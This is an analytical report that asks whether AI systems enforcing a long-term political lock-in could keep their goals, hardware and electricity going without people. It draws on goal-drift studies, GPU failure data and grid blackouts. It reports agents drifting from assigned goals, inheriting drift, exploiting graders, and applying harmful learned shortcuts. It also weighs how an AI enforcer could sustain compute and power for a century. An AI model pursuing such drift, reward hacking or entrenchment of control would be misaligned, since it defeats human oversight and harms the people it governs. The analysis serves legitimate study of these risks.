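Since 2025, researchers have been measuring goal drift in AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions, then sent it news and emails that encouraged the opposite. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparison with runs without this pressure. Agents with a plainly worded profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful instruction reduced drift in every case.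 The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but all four models drifted to some degree.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of them, drifted more than trivially over 30 rounds of trading. This suggests that developers can largely train away drift under simple pressure.

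These trials are short compared with a lock-in. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes a much longer one, Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 20 million tokens take a little over two days. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it collapsed into a loop and rarely recovered. These collapses showed no clear link to how full the model's working memory was.

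### Resets

There is good evidence that resets remove one source of drift, accumulated memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports tests in which several language models drew on stored records of their past successes and failures. The models sometimes behaved unsafely when they had these records, but none did without them. The weights were the same in both conditions, so restoring the agent's original memory would have undone the change.

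*Agent Drift* (2026) makes a similar point about groups of agents, whose behaviour can shift without retraining because their earlier outputs return to them through shared memory. Summaries are a particular problem because an agent that can't keep its whole history in view summarises it, and later summarises the summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how meaning shifts with repeated summarising, and proposes measuring the shift against a reference record of what is true. An enforcer could go further by keeping complete records under error correction and writing every new summary from the originals.

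But a fresh copy still has to learn what has happened since it was created, and Menon and colleagues found that a model can inherit drift this way. They had newer models take over the portfolio after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, now moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it. In a variant where the agent had to return to its main goal after a temporary one, several models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old, wrong holdings. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the takeover tests. Most models recovered well in a second setting, a simulated emergency room, so whether a model inherits drift depends heavily on the task.

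A reset judge is therefore only as reliable as its briefing, which the systems suspected of drifting may have written. *AGI and Lock-in* addresses part of this problem by suggesting that several fresh copies be given different summaries and allowed to confer. That should work as long as some of the summaries come from records that no drifting system has edited.

Formation Research lists regular restarts among the ways to break a lock-in. A restarted system returns to goals and knowledge that no longer fit the world, and rivals may act while it catches up. An enforcer could avoid this by resetting a few machines at a time, but only if it had enough machines for the rest to stay in control.

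### Supervisors and votes

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives some support to using less-changed copies as supervisors. When agents improve themselves by generating material and grading it, they can learn to exploit the grader, and the fault compounds from one cycle to the next. A frozen grader, which doesn't learn along with the agent, can stop this.

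A frozen judge has to recognise drift. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this is difficult while a task is running, because drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. Checking only at the end may reveal the problem after much of the work is done. The paper's approach is to train a separate agent to detect and correct drift. This may well improve supervision, but the institution would then have to check the goals of another learning system.

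There is also no agreed standard for what the supervisor should accept. Voting works well on bits because they either match or don't, but a change in goals may be what the original instruction required in new circumstances. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent that changes its priorities because new intelligence has come in. Distinguishing such an agent from one that has begun to pursue a mistaken reading of its orders remains an open problem. This problem might not matter much for a regime with a simple goal, such as keeping one family in power, but it would come up constantly for one that wanted to preserve a whole constitution.

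Votes help against random drift, which is all that Finnveden and colleagues claim for them. If each of 101 copies has an independent 20% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. But if a persuasive argument or a corrupted record raises each copy's chance of error to 60%, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, which is worse than asking a single copy. The takeover experiments showed both kinds of error. Results varied a lot between runs of the same model, which a vote would smooth out, but the drifted record also pushed many runs in the same direction. Using different models as voters would help, since GPT-5.1 resisted where others failed, but the institution would then have to be sure that all of them shared the values it wanted to preserve.

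### Could the enforcer stop learning?

The surest way to prevent drift from learning is to build a system that doesn't learn, but such a system might not be able to look after itself in a changing world. In *GLOVE* (2026), researchers let agents build up memories in one environment and then changed it. On a simulated shopping site, one agent design's success rate fell from 85% to zero after the meaning of some elements changed. In a simple grid game, another's fell from 80% to zero after the layout changed. Agents that checked their memories against the new environment and rewrote the outdated ones recovered to around 90% on the shopping site, but rewriting memories is a form of learning, so it brings back the risk of drift. Current agents are also often poor at updating their memories. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites a benchmark in which they averaged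 well under 40% at keeping their memories in line with a changing world.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution with enough power could choose stagnation, which would leave its AI systems with little to learn. They accept that a civilisation that stopped developing too early might be unable to leave the Earth before it becomes uninhabitable. This would not be a problem for a lock-in of a few million years, because the Earth would still be habitable.

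The reply works for changes that people cause, such as a new philosophy book, which a regime can ban. But a regime can't stop rivers from moving, ores from running out or its own equipment from ageing in ways nobody has seen before. Machines that maintain themselves for a million years would have to keep solving new practical problems even if society didn't change.

That is dangerous if practical learning affects values. Finnveden and colleagues think technological progress alone is unlikely to cause much drift, and they suggest that copies with less exposure to a problem should approve each new design. Although a lesson about pump corrosion seems unlikely to change a machine's view of who should rule, *Your Agent May Misevolve* found that similarly practical memories, of what had worked and what hadn't, weakened models' safety. In some cases, the agents learned shortcuts that had scored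 well and applied them where they did harm. A stagnant regime would therefore still have to retest its repair machines' loyalty whenever they learned something new, and maintain the computers that did the testing.

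## How long AI computing hardware lasts without replacement

The computers that test an enforcer's loyalty and turn its values into decisions need working chips. Companies that operate many GPUs have published extensive data on failure rates, but most of the rates combine interruptions with permanent failures. An enforcer could survive many interruptions if software can restart its machines, but each permanent failure leaves it with one fewer chip.

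### What the fleet studies count

In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from the software company Lablup. The GPUs in such a job work in step, so one fault can stop all of them. The rate was about 17 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs.

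Many of these interruptions had causes other than a broken chip. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned compilation of failure data, lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, 72 from GPU memory, 54 from software bugs, 35 from network switches and cables, 32 from unplanned maintenance, and smaller numbers from other causes. The 220 GPU and memory faults work out to an annual rate of about 9% of the fleet. This is a reasonable upper estimate for permanent GPU failures, because a reset or restart probably cleared some of these faults.

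Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times, but more than three machines may have broken. Automation can swap in a spare machine and leave the broken one for a technician to fix later, and that repair wouldn't necessarily count as an intervention in the training run.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) covers 11 months of operation at two other Meta clusters. These had about 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, and ran 4 million jobs over more than 150 million GPU-hours. Programs checked each server every five minutes. When a server failed a serious check, the scheduler removed it, restarted its jobs elsewhere and kept it out of use until it passed again.

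According to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, the larger of the two clusters had between 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, depending on the period. Because the rate varied sevenfold within one cluster in less than a year, any single failure rate is only a rough guide. About 1.2% of that cluster's servers were "lemons", which passed the standard checks but repeatedly caused jobs to fail, and they affected 13% of each day's jobs.

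Newer hardware shows a similar pattern. In late 2025, Lablup monitored 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which came out after the H100, and recorded 17 failures in 55 days. That is about 22 failures per 100 GPUs per year, slightly more than in the Llama 3 run, although 17 failures is a small sample. Ten of the failures produced an Nvidia error code. According to Nvidia's guidance, a reset or reboot should clear eight of those, and a software restart should clear the other two. Operators also excluded some servers from jobs, either as a precaution or because the servers had become slow. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

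Maintenance records also mix hardware failures with other problems. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, sorted the repair tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 41% of them, software 46%, and the building or its surroundings 13%. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering interrupted training jobs, reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs just by restarting on the same machines. Counting every such failure as a dead chip would therefore greatly overestimate how fast a fleet shrinks.

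### How many chips staff actually replaced

The most direct evidence comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 of its A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, a total of 11.7 million GPU-hours. Staff replaced four A100s, which had 14,821 critical errors as a group, and two H100s, which had 1,821.

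These replacements come to about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year. Both rates are far below the 9% from Llama 3, but they are based on only six failed chips. Two of those were H100s, so the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. Many of the H100s were also new and lightly used.

The Delta data don't support the floor of about 3% a year for permanent failures given in *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*. That number comes from a memory fault. An H100 has 512 spare rows of memory to replace rows that go bad, and replacement fails when the spares for one part of the memory run out. Cui and colleagues counted eight such failures, equivalent to 3.3% of the H100s per year. But staff replaced only two GPUs for memory trouble, and the hardware could often contain the error by stopping the affected job and closing off the bad memory. The 3.3% is better used as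 a middle estimate, since a chip that has used up its spare rows is probably closer to permanent failure.

The low replacement rates also depended on people. During Delta's testing period, a memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring system had triggered a reset. Software could trigger such resets, but repairing a GPU's lost connection to the server is harder to automate. The connection often fails because repeated heating and cooling has worked a contact loose. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on diagnosing faulty servers, notes that many hardware failures need only one component removed and reconnected. Without staff to make this small repair, a chip that still works would be permanently out of use.

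The longest detailed record of GPU lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran for almost seven years until 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU life from its 18,688 GPU positions. Over that time, Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs three times, twice to fix their mechanical assembly and once to fix their circuit boards. The available records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, which implies over 11,000 replacements.

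*SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of 19,319 of the Titan GPUs, counts only each GPU's first failure. This was a lost connection in 1,127 GPUs and a memory error too large to correct in 3,093, together 22% of the GPUs. Some of these GPUs failed again later, so a first failure was not always permanent.

Titan shows that averages can mislead, because a flaw in the boards or their assembly can make many units fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* describes another such flaw, a brittle solder that forced the manufacturer, Cray, to repair cabinets before the machine had passed its final tests. An unattended fleet with such a defect could lose much of its capacity in a few years, however reliable its chips were.

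### How quickly an unattended fleet would shrink

Suppose an enforcer starts with a million GPUs and nobody replaces any of them. The table applies the exponential survival formula to the rates above. The last column adds wear-out, using the earlier ageing curve for chips that last 20 years on average (a Weibull shape b of 3).

| Yearly loss | What the rate counts | Half lost | 99% lost | 99% lost, with wear-out |
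|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | Llama 3 chip and memory faults | 8 years | 51 years | 28 years |
| 3.3% | Delta H100s, spare memory rows used up | 21 years | 140 years | 34 years |
| 0.8% | Delta H100s replaced | 84 years | 560 years | 36 years |
| 0.4% | Delta A100s replaced | 190 years | 1,260 years | 37 years |

If failure rates stayed constant, the fleet would shrink to 10,000 GPUs after 51 to 1,260 years. The longer times aren't believable, because they are extrapolated from chips observed for at most two and a half years. If the chips also wear out, the range narrows to 28 to 37 years, and it hardly matters which of today's failure rates is right. The result then depends mainly on how long chips can run before they wear out, which short studies can't measure.

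The assumed average of 20 years may be too long. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) assumes that designers give processors enough margin for 5 to 10 years of normal wear. If chips wore out after 10 years on average, 99% of the fleet would be gone in 16 to 19 years. But a chip doesn't necessarily stop working as soon as it uses up its design margin. Microsoft ran one generation of GPUs in its cloud for nine years, and Google has kept some of its own AI chips fully busy for seven or eight, according to *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*. Both companies had technicians to replace whatever broke.

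AI Impacts' estimate of GPU lifetimes is close to the five or six years over which large cloud companies depreciate their GPUs. But companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. A regime that had stopped technical progress would have no better chips to buy, so it could keep using its old ones until they failed.

Chips wear out because use slowly changes their materials. Electrical stress makes transistors switch more slowly and can break down the thin insulation inside them, while current gradually moves metal atoms in the wiring. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs in AI training, lists these processes among the causes of permanent faults. A chip with slowed transistors may at first make errors only at high speed, so an enforcer that noticed the problem in time could get more years out of the chip by running it more slowly.

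### The parts around the chip

A working GPU can become useless when another part of its server fails. Wen and colleagues describe servers with more than 100 replaceable parts, including processors, memory, network equipment and cables. If each of 100 essential parts had a one in a thousand chance of failing permanently in a year, about 10% of the servers would stop each year even if no GPU failed. A typical server holds eight GPUs, so each of these failures would leave eight working GPUs unusable.

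The software also has to keep using a server's remaining GPUs after one fails. If a server with eight GPUs became useless when one failed, a yearly loss of 3.3% per chip would become 26% per server, and half the servers would be gone in less than three years.

Better software avoids this. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Huawei that keeps a language model running after one of its AI chips fails. The system moves the failed chip's work to other chips and reconnects the rest, and it can then keep running without the failed chip. In a test with 80 chips, this took 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 for a full restart. If the failed chip held the only copy of some of the model's weights, the system can load them onto another chip or do without them. Losing one thirty-second of the specialised sub-networks in the model DeepSeek V3 barely reduced its accuracy. A fleet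 with this kind of software would slow down gradually as chips failed, but software cannot keep chips running if their building's only power supply fails.

Fans and pumps probably wear out sooner than chips because they have moving parts. Makers typically expect a tenth of server fans to fail within 50,000 to 70,000 hours, or about six to eight years. Most servers can keep running after a fan fails, but the remaining fans then work harder and the chips may run hotter. In liquid-cooled data centres, one pump can serve many servers, and its seals and coolant need maintenance. Power supplies contain capacitors that slowly dry out, roughly twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature.

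Fleet studies provide little evidence about this kind of wear because most of them cover new equipment over a short time. Power supplies caused only three of the 419 interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training, but that period was under 3% of a fan's rated life. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, attributes most server failures in its cluster to power faults. The company that owned the machines fixed them promptly.

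Network links seem to last longer than GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, in which 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches crashed or had a critical error. Both rates are below 1% a year, and a restart would presumably bring some of the switches back. But a dead switch can cut off every server in its rack, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches. If one fails, the server stays connected but depends on the other until someone replaces the failed switch.

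### Cooler chips, lighter work and spares

Chips last longer if they run cooler. Titan had its cooling units at the bottom of each cabinet, so the GPUs at the top were the hottest. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, found that these lost their connections earliest. They estimated that a GPU in the bottom third of a cabinet kept its connection about 1.9 times as long as one in the top third. The comparison covers only one type of failure in one older batch of GPUs, but it suggests that better cooling could add years to a fleet's life.

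GPUs probably also last longer under lighter workloads. Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger of Meta's two research clusters, which trained large language models among other things, as in the smaller one, which mostly did computer vision. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* attributes the difference to the workloads. An AI enforcing a lock-in might need much less computation after suppressing its opponents than a company training new models does, so it could run its chips slowly or leave many of them off.

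The GPUs the enforcer left switched off would serve as spares. At the 3.3% failure rate, with wear-out included, a GPU lasts about 14 years on average. If the enforcer ran a tenth of its GPUs and the rest stayed perfect in storage, it could keep that number running for about 130 years. If 1% of the spares went bad each year, it could do so for about 80 years. Some loss is likely, because stored electronics can corrode and their capacitors age even when unused.

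These spares would have to be installed in advance and connected to power, cooling and the network, so that software could switch them on. Fans, power supplies and switches would need spares too. Still, an enforcer that planned for this from the start and could do its work with a small part of its fleet could plausibly keep computing for a century without new chips.

### What automated recovery can fix

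Recovery from interruptions is improving fast. In 2025, Microsoft researchers ran a cluster of about 1,700 to 2,100 AI accelerators, chips of a new type whose faults nobody yet knew well. At first the cluster had 5.5 disruptions a day, which is more than one a year per accelerator. The researchers describe in *SIGMA* (2025) how they automated the response:

1. Software compares each job's speed and error signals with its normal behaviour, and finds the faulty server.
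2. It removes that server from the pool and restarts the job on healthy ones.
3. If a reboot doesn't fix the server, it files a repair request with a diagnosis attached.
4. The cloud provider's system takes the broken machine away and supplies a healthy one, which must pass a set of tests before it can join the pool.

A language model also investigates unfamiliar faults and writes rules so the system can recognise them next time. Between March and July, the share of hardware incidents resolved without people rose from 43% to 98%, and the average time to restart a job fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes.

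An incident counts as resolved once the job can continue, even if the broken machine still needs repair. Repair time depended mainly on outside servicing schedules. *SIGMA* also reports that it could return a server to the pool in about five hours, down from 56, but this assumes that a replacement machine is immediately available.

The cluster's largest jobs used 2,048 of its 2,144 accelerators, which left 96 spare. Without technicians, those spares would last about six months at the 9% annual loss rate from Llama 3, or about 16 months at 3.3%. After that, the automation would still work, but it would have to restart jobs on fewer and fewer accelerators.

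Other operators report similar progress, though some report less than Microsoft. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that 89 of the 99 failures recorded in one training deployment were resolved automatically. Lablup's system made 12 series of automatic retries after failures, and only a third of them got the job running again. Retrying doesn't help much if the fault remains. Manual recovery did worse, succeeding an eighth of the time.

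Software can also predict some failures. The system that Sun and colleagues built for ByteDance gave a median warning of 17 to 36 hours for the faults it caught, depending on the type of fault. An enforcer could use the warning to move work off a chip before it failed, but this would not prevent the failure.

As of November 2026, Google uses a neural network to diagnose broken servers but relies on technicians to repair them. The network, *HardwareDx*, uses test results and a map of how a server's parts connect to identify the faulty ones. Its precision and recall are both above 95% for each part, so it rarely flags a healthy part or misses a broken one. Google has run it for six months in more than 50 clusters, where it cut downtime by 18.3% for GPU servers and 16.1% for servers with Google's own AI chips. After the network recommends a repair and a technician carries it out, the server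 goes through hours of tests. If it still fails, the process starts again, and after too many rounds, expert technicians take over the diagnosis as well.

### Hardware that nobody can reach

Microsoft's Project Natick tested how ordinary servers fare when technicians can't reach them. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 855 servers on the seabed off Orkney in Scotland, sealed in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen. Six of them failed in just over two years, compared with 8 of 135 similar servers on land. The annual failure rates were therefore about 0.3% under water and 2.8% on land. Microsoft suspected that the underwater servers did better because nitrogen doesn't corrode parts as oxygen does, and because nobody was there to bump into them.

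Natick is good evidence that a sealed data centre can do better without people for a few years. It is weaker evidence about decades, because the test ended before the servers were old enough for their fans and chips to usually wear out. Microsoft designed the cylinder to run without maintenance for up to five years, after which a ship would raise it and engineers would refill it with new servers. The servers also weren't the hot, densely packed GPU machines that run most AI today, and their power came by cable from shore. An enforcer could still copy what worked, such as the dry nitrogen and the steady temperature.

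Computers in orbit are also hard to replace, and they are exposed to radiation. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent ordinary servers to the International Space Station in 2017, protected mainly by software that slowed or paused them in bad conditions. They were still working when they came back in 2019, but 9 of their 20 solid-state drives had failed. In 2025, Google put one of its AI chips in a proton beam to test whether it could survive in a satellite. The chip's memory began to misbehave at nearly three times the radiation dose that Google expects over five years in orbit behind shielding. The chip had not failed permanently even at 20 times the expected dose. Such a satellite might therefore fail from something other than radiation.

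*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate* estimates how quickly a data centre in orbit would lose its GPUs, since nobody could replace them there. Its central guess is that 4% would fail each year (range 2.5% to 6%), leaving about four fifths working after five years. Few orbital projects plan for much longer than five years. The satellite that the startup Starcloud launched in November 2025, with a single H100, was a short demonstration.

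Some spacecraft have lasted much longer. The two Voyager probes left Earth in 1977, and both were still sending data in 2025, after 48 years without physical repairs. So electronics can run for nearly half a century if engineers choose simple, robust parts and include backups. But each Voyager's computers have only about 70 kilobytes of memory in total, roughly a millionth of what one H100 has. An H100 also has far smaller, more tightly packed transistors and uses more electricity than a whole Voyager probe, so it has many more ways to fail.

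The Voyagers have also needed a lot of help from the ground. In November 2023, a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed and the probe began to send meaningless data. Engineers spent months identifying the chip, partly from documents written decades earlier. They then split up the software stored there and moved the pieces to other parts of the memory, a repair the probe could not have made itself. In April 2024, the probe again sent readable data about its own condition.

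Ground controllers can also cause faults. In July 2023, a mistaken command pointed Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth and cut off contact. Engineers restored it about two weeks later with a very strong signal. If they had failed, the probe would have corrected its own aim that October, because its designers had foreseen a lost signal and programmed it to reset its orientation several times a year. They had no such routine for the failed memory chip. An AI system on board might be able to work out a repair for that kind of fault by itself, as long as the fault had not disabled the AI's own computer.

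## Electricity, cooling and global disasters

Most AI chips depend on public grids, which people adjust, fuel and repair around the clock. If those people left, the chips would probably lose power within days, even if they could have worked for decades. The Voyager probes don't depend on a grid because each carries its own power supply, which converts heat from several kilograms of plutonium into electricity.

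### What happens when grid operators stop

A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so power plants must match what customers use from second to second. If customers draw more than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. Automatic controls correct small mismatches by opening steam or water valves. Operators correct larger ones by starting more plants or cutting off customers. If frequency or voltage strays too far, protective relays disconnect generators and lines to save them from damage. The remaining generators must then supply more, which can trigger further disconnections.

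The Texas grid came close to complete collapse in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled many power plants. At one point, operators had nine minutes to stop relays from disconnecting about 17,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, according to NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, part of the official investigation. They ordered utilities to cut off customers, and the grid's frequency recovered after more than four minutes below the danger level. Without operators, the whole grid might well have blacked out that night.

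No one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended. SDStaff Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* gives an engineer's estimate for the United States and Canada, based partly on many months in power-plant control rooms. At a coal plant, bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply or more. Without the bulldozers, output could start to fall after two to four hours. Staff also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average, so many unattended coal plants would shut down within 12 to 18 hours.

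Other plants could run longer. Una worked at a gas-turbine plant that ran for three days at a time with almost no attention, but it depended on a pipeline, and pipelines would probably lose pressure in one to three days. Nuclear plants might run for a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants for days or weeks. The grid connecting them would fail earlier, leaving most of the two countries without power within 24 hours.

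When Una wrote, coal supplied 51% of US electricity. Coal now supplies about a sixth, and gas about 40%. Gas plants need less attention but store little fuel on site, so a present-day estimate would depend more on pipelines.

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre until its diesel generators start. Crump (2022), in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*, estimates that backup batteries for telecommunications last four to eight hours. Generator fuel at phone masts and data centres lasts somewhat beyond 24 to 48 hours. More fuel would be hard to get, because filling stations also need electricity. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010), in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, studied a hypothetical two-week blackout across several German states for the country's parliament. They concluded that reviving the phone networks would be practically impossible,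 since workers would have to charge thousands of batteries and refill the fuel tanks. Gas generators are also vulnerable, because the compressors that supply their gas may run on electricity (National Academies, *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System*, 2012).

| Time without staff | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | A single disturbance can bring down a national grid | Documented in Spain and Portugal |
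| 2–4 hours | Coal plants may start to lose output | Estimated |
| 4–8 hours | Telecommunications batteries run out | Typical equipment |
| 12–18 hours | Many coal plants shut down | Estimated |
| 24 hours | Most of the US and Canada has no power | Estimated |
| 1–3 days | Gas pipelines lose pressure | Estimated |
| 2 days or somewhat more | Many data centres run out of generator fuel | Typical equipment |
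| A week | Only a few isolated sites still have power | Estimated |

Nuclear plants bring a further danger because a reactor that has shut down still produces heat, and most designs need powered pumps to remove it. US plants generally keep about a week of diesel for backup power. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled the backup power and three reactor cores melted within days. An enforcer that relied on ordinary reactors would therefore have to keep cooling them even when it didn't need their electricity.

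AI systems could do much of the work in control rooms, because operators already control many switches and generators through computers. This would prevent the earliest failures in the table, but power plants would still need fuel and repairs. Una also considers a gradual loss of staff, in which the remaining operators have time to prepare. Coal plants then have 45 to 60 days of fuel, or six months or more at reduced output, and nuclear plants can run for perhaps a year or more before refuelling. Hydroelectric plants continue until an essential part breaks. These times are a better guide to how long electricity would last for an enforcer that has control software but no robots.

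### How Spain and Portugal went dark in 27 seconds

Even a fully staffed grid can fail faster than people can react. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal, with nearly 60 million people between them, lost all power on their mainlands. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, describes a collapse that began at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW in several provinces one second after that. By 12:33:21, the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The entire system was down three seconds later.

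The problem was high voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When generators disconnected, the grid could absorb less reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. Both countries' automatic defences cut off customers, which helps when frequency falls but couldn't stop the voltage from rising.

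Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Only 58% of their capacity was in use, because operators had to connect them manually and ran out of time. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, the investigators want to automate such steps. ENTSO-E notes on its *28 April 2025 Blackout* page that the technology for its recommendations already exists. An AI system running the grid might therefore have prevented this blackout.

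Restarting the grid was much slower. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Most power plants need electricity to start, so engineers first had to find some that could start without it, which they call a black start. ENTSO-E (2025) gives this preliminary chronology:

1. At 12:44, operators re-energised a line from France, and at 13:04 the connection to Morocco.
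2. By about 13:30, several Spanish hydroelectric plants had begun black starts.
3. Portugal's two black-start plants got going at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts.
4. Portugal's main grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00.

Between these steps, operators built up small working islands by adding some generation and then some customers, and finally joined the islands together. The Spanish nuclear regulator (CSN) reports in its *Summary Report on the Events and Actions of the NPPs* (2026) that they often had to repeat steps because their instructions assumed that only part of the grid had failed. Outside power took 5 to 15 hours to reach the nuclear plants. All four running reactors had shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators supplied the plants. One generator at the Trillo plant failed to start, and another replaced it.

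In the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the last customers got their power back after about 17 hours, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by the British energy research centre UKERC. Skilled staff therefore needed most of a day to restart a grid whose equipment was largely intact. They also had outside help. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) describes how Spain's recovery began with power from France and Morocco. If every grid in the world had stopped, each would have needed a black start, which means restarting without outside power. UKERC's analysis puts large blackouts at one or two a year worldwide, so an AI enforcer would soon need to restart a grid itself.

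### The fuel loop in Texas

In Texas, the grid kept running, but power plants and their fuel supply disabled each other. An average of 34,000 MW of generation, equal to nearly half of the winter's peak demand, was out of service for more than two days. Operators cut off as much as 20,000 MW of demand at once, and the cuts lasted almost three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages.

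During the cold weather of February 2021, 1,045 generating units across Texas and neighbouring states had 4,124 failures, reductions in output or failed starts. Freezing caused 44% of these, often by blocking the thin pipes that lead to sensors or by coating wind-turbine blades with ice. Fuel problems caused another 31%. According to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a presentation by the federal energy regulator FERC, most of the outages should not have happened, because 81% occurred at temperatures warmer than the plants' stated design minimum.

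Gas production in Texas fell by 70% from its January average. Wells froze, and power losses at gas facilities caused about a fifth of the drop. Grid operators caused some of those losses when they cut power to save the grid, because most gas facilities weren't on the lists of critical customers. The cuts therefore reduced the grid's own fuel supply. Production recovered when the weather warmed.

Better planning can break this loop, for example by exempting gas facilities from power cuts. But an enforcer's power system would have many such loops, and some may only be discovered in a crisis. The enforcer would also need machines that could thaw a frozen sensor in the field.

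### What years of neglect do to a grid

A grid with staff but too little maintenance declines much more slowly. South Africa has had scheduled power cuts (load shedding) since 2007. It had cuts on 205 days in 2022 and 335 days in 2023, according to NTU (2025), a university in Singapore. NTU attributes the cuts to deferred maintenance at ageing coal plants, along with mismanagement, corruption and a lack of new investment.

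In 2023, South Africa's treasury had outside experts inspect the 14 coal power stations of Eskom, the state electricity company. The stations could supply only about 51% of their capacity on average, TechCentral reported, compared with an international benchmark of about 78%. Managers had postponed maintenance to keep the plants running. When they did stop a plant, they made quick fixes instead of restoring it fully, according to Mining Weekly's *Assessment of Eskom coal fleet*. The delays and quick fixes caused more breakdowns later.

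vgbe's 2023 assessment, *Why Eskom's coal plants are failing*, found that Eskom's maintenance budgets were above international benchmarks, so money wasn't the main shortage. The plants were failing partly because the company had outsourced work to people who didn't know them. An enforcer could have the same problem with general-purpose repair robots if nobody had recorded how each old plant behaved.

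Eskom began a recovery plan in April 2023, which a government debt-relief package of 254 billion rand helped pay for. The company took more plants out of service for proper repairs, and planned maintenance reached 12.76% of capacity in its 2025 financial year, according to Eskom's *South Africa returns to work* (2026). Engineering News' *No loadshedding foreseen this summer* reports that long repairs and new units restored 7,800 MW. Average unplanned outages fell from 16,167 MW to 9,092 MW over three years, according to SAnews' *Eskom turns to sustaining gains* (2026). SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 the country had gone more than 560 days without load shedding and the fleet's availability had reached 68%.

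Puerto Rico's grid was already neglected when Hurricane Maria struck in September 2017. The island's public power company had for years put off replacing old plants and cutting trees near its lines, and it had filed for bankruptcy that July. The storm cut off power to all of the company's roughly 1.5 million customers. The last of them waited about 11 months to get it back, even though thousands of workers came from the US mainland and crews put up some 50,000 poles. The grid remained fragile. On 31 December 2024, a cable failure blacked out most of the island, and in April 2025 vegetation touching a line, combined with a fault in the protective equipment, blacked out all of it.

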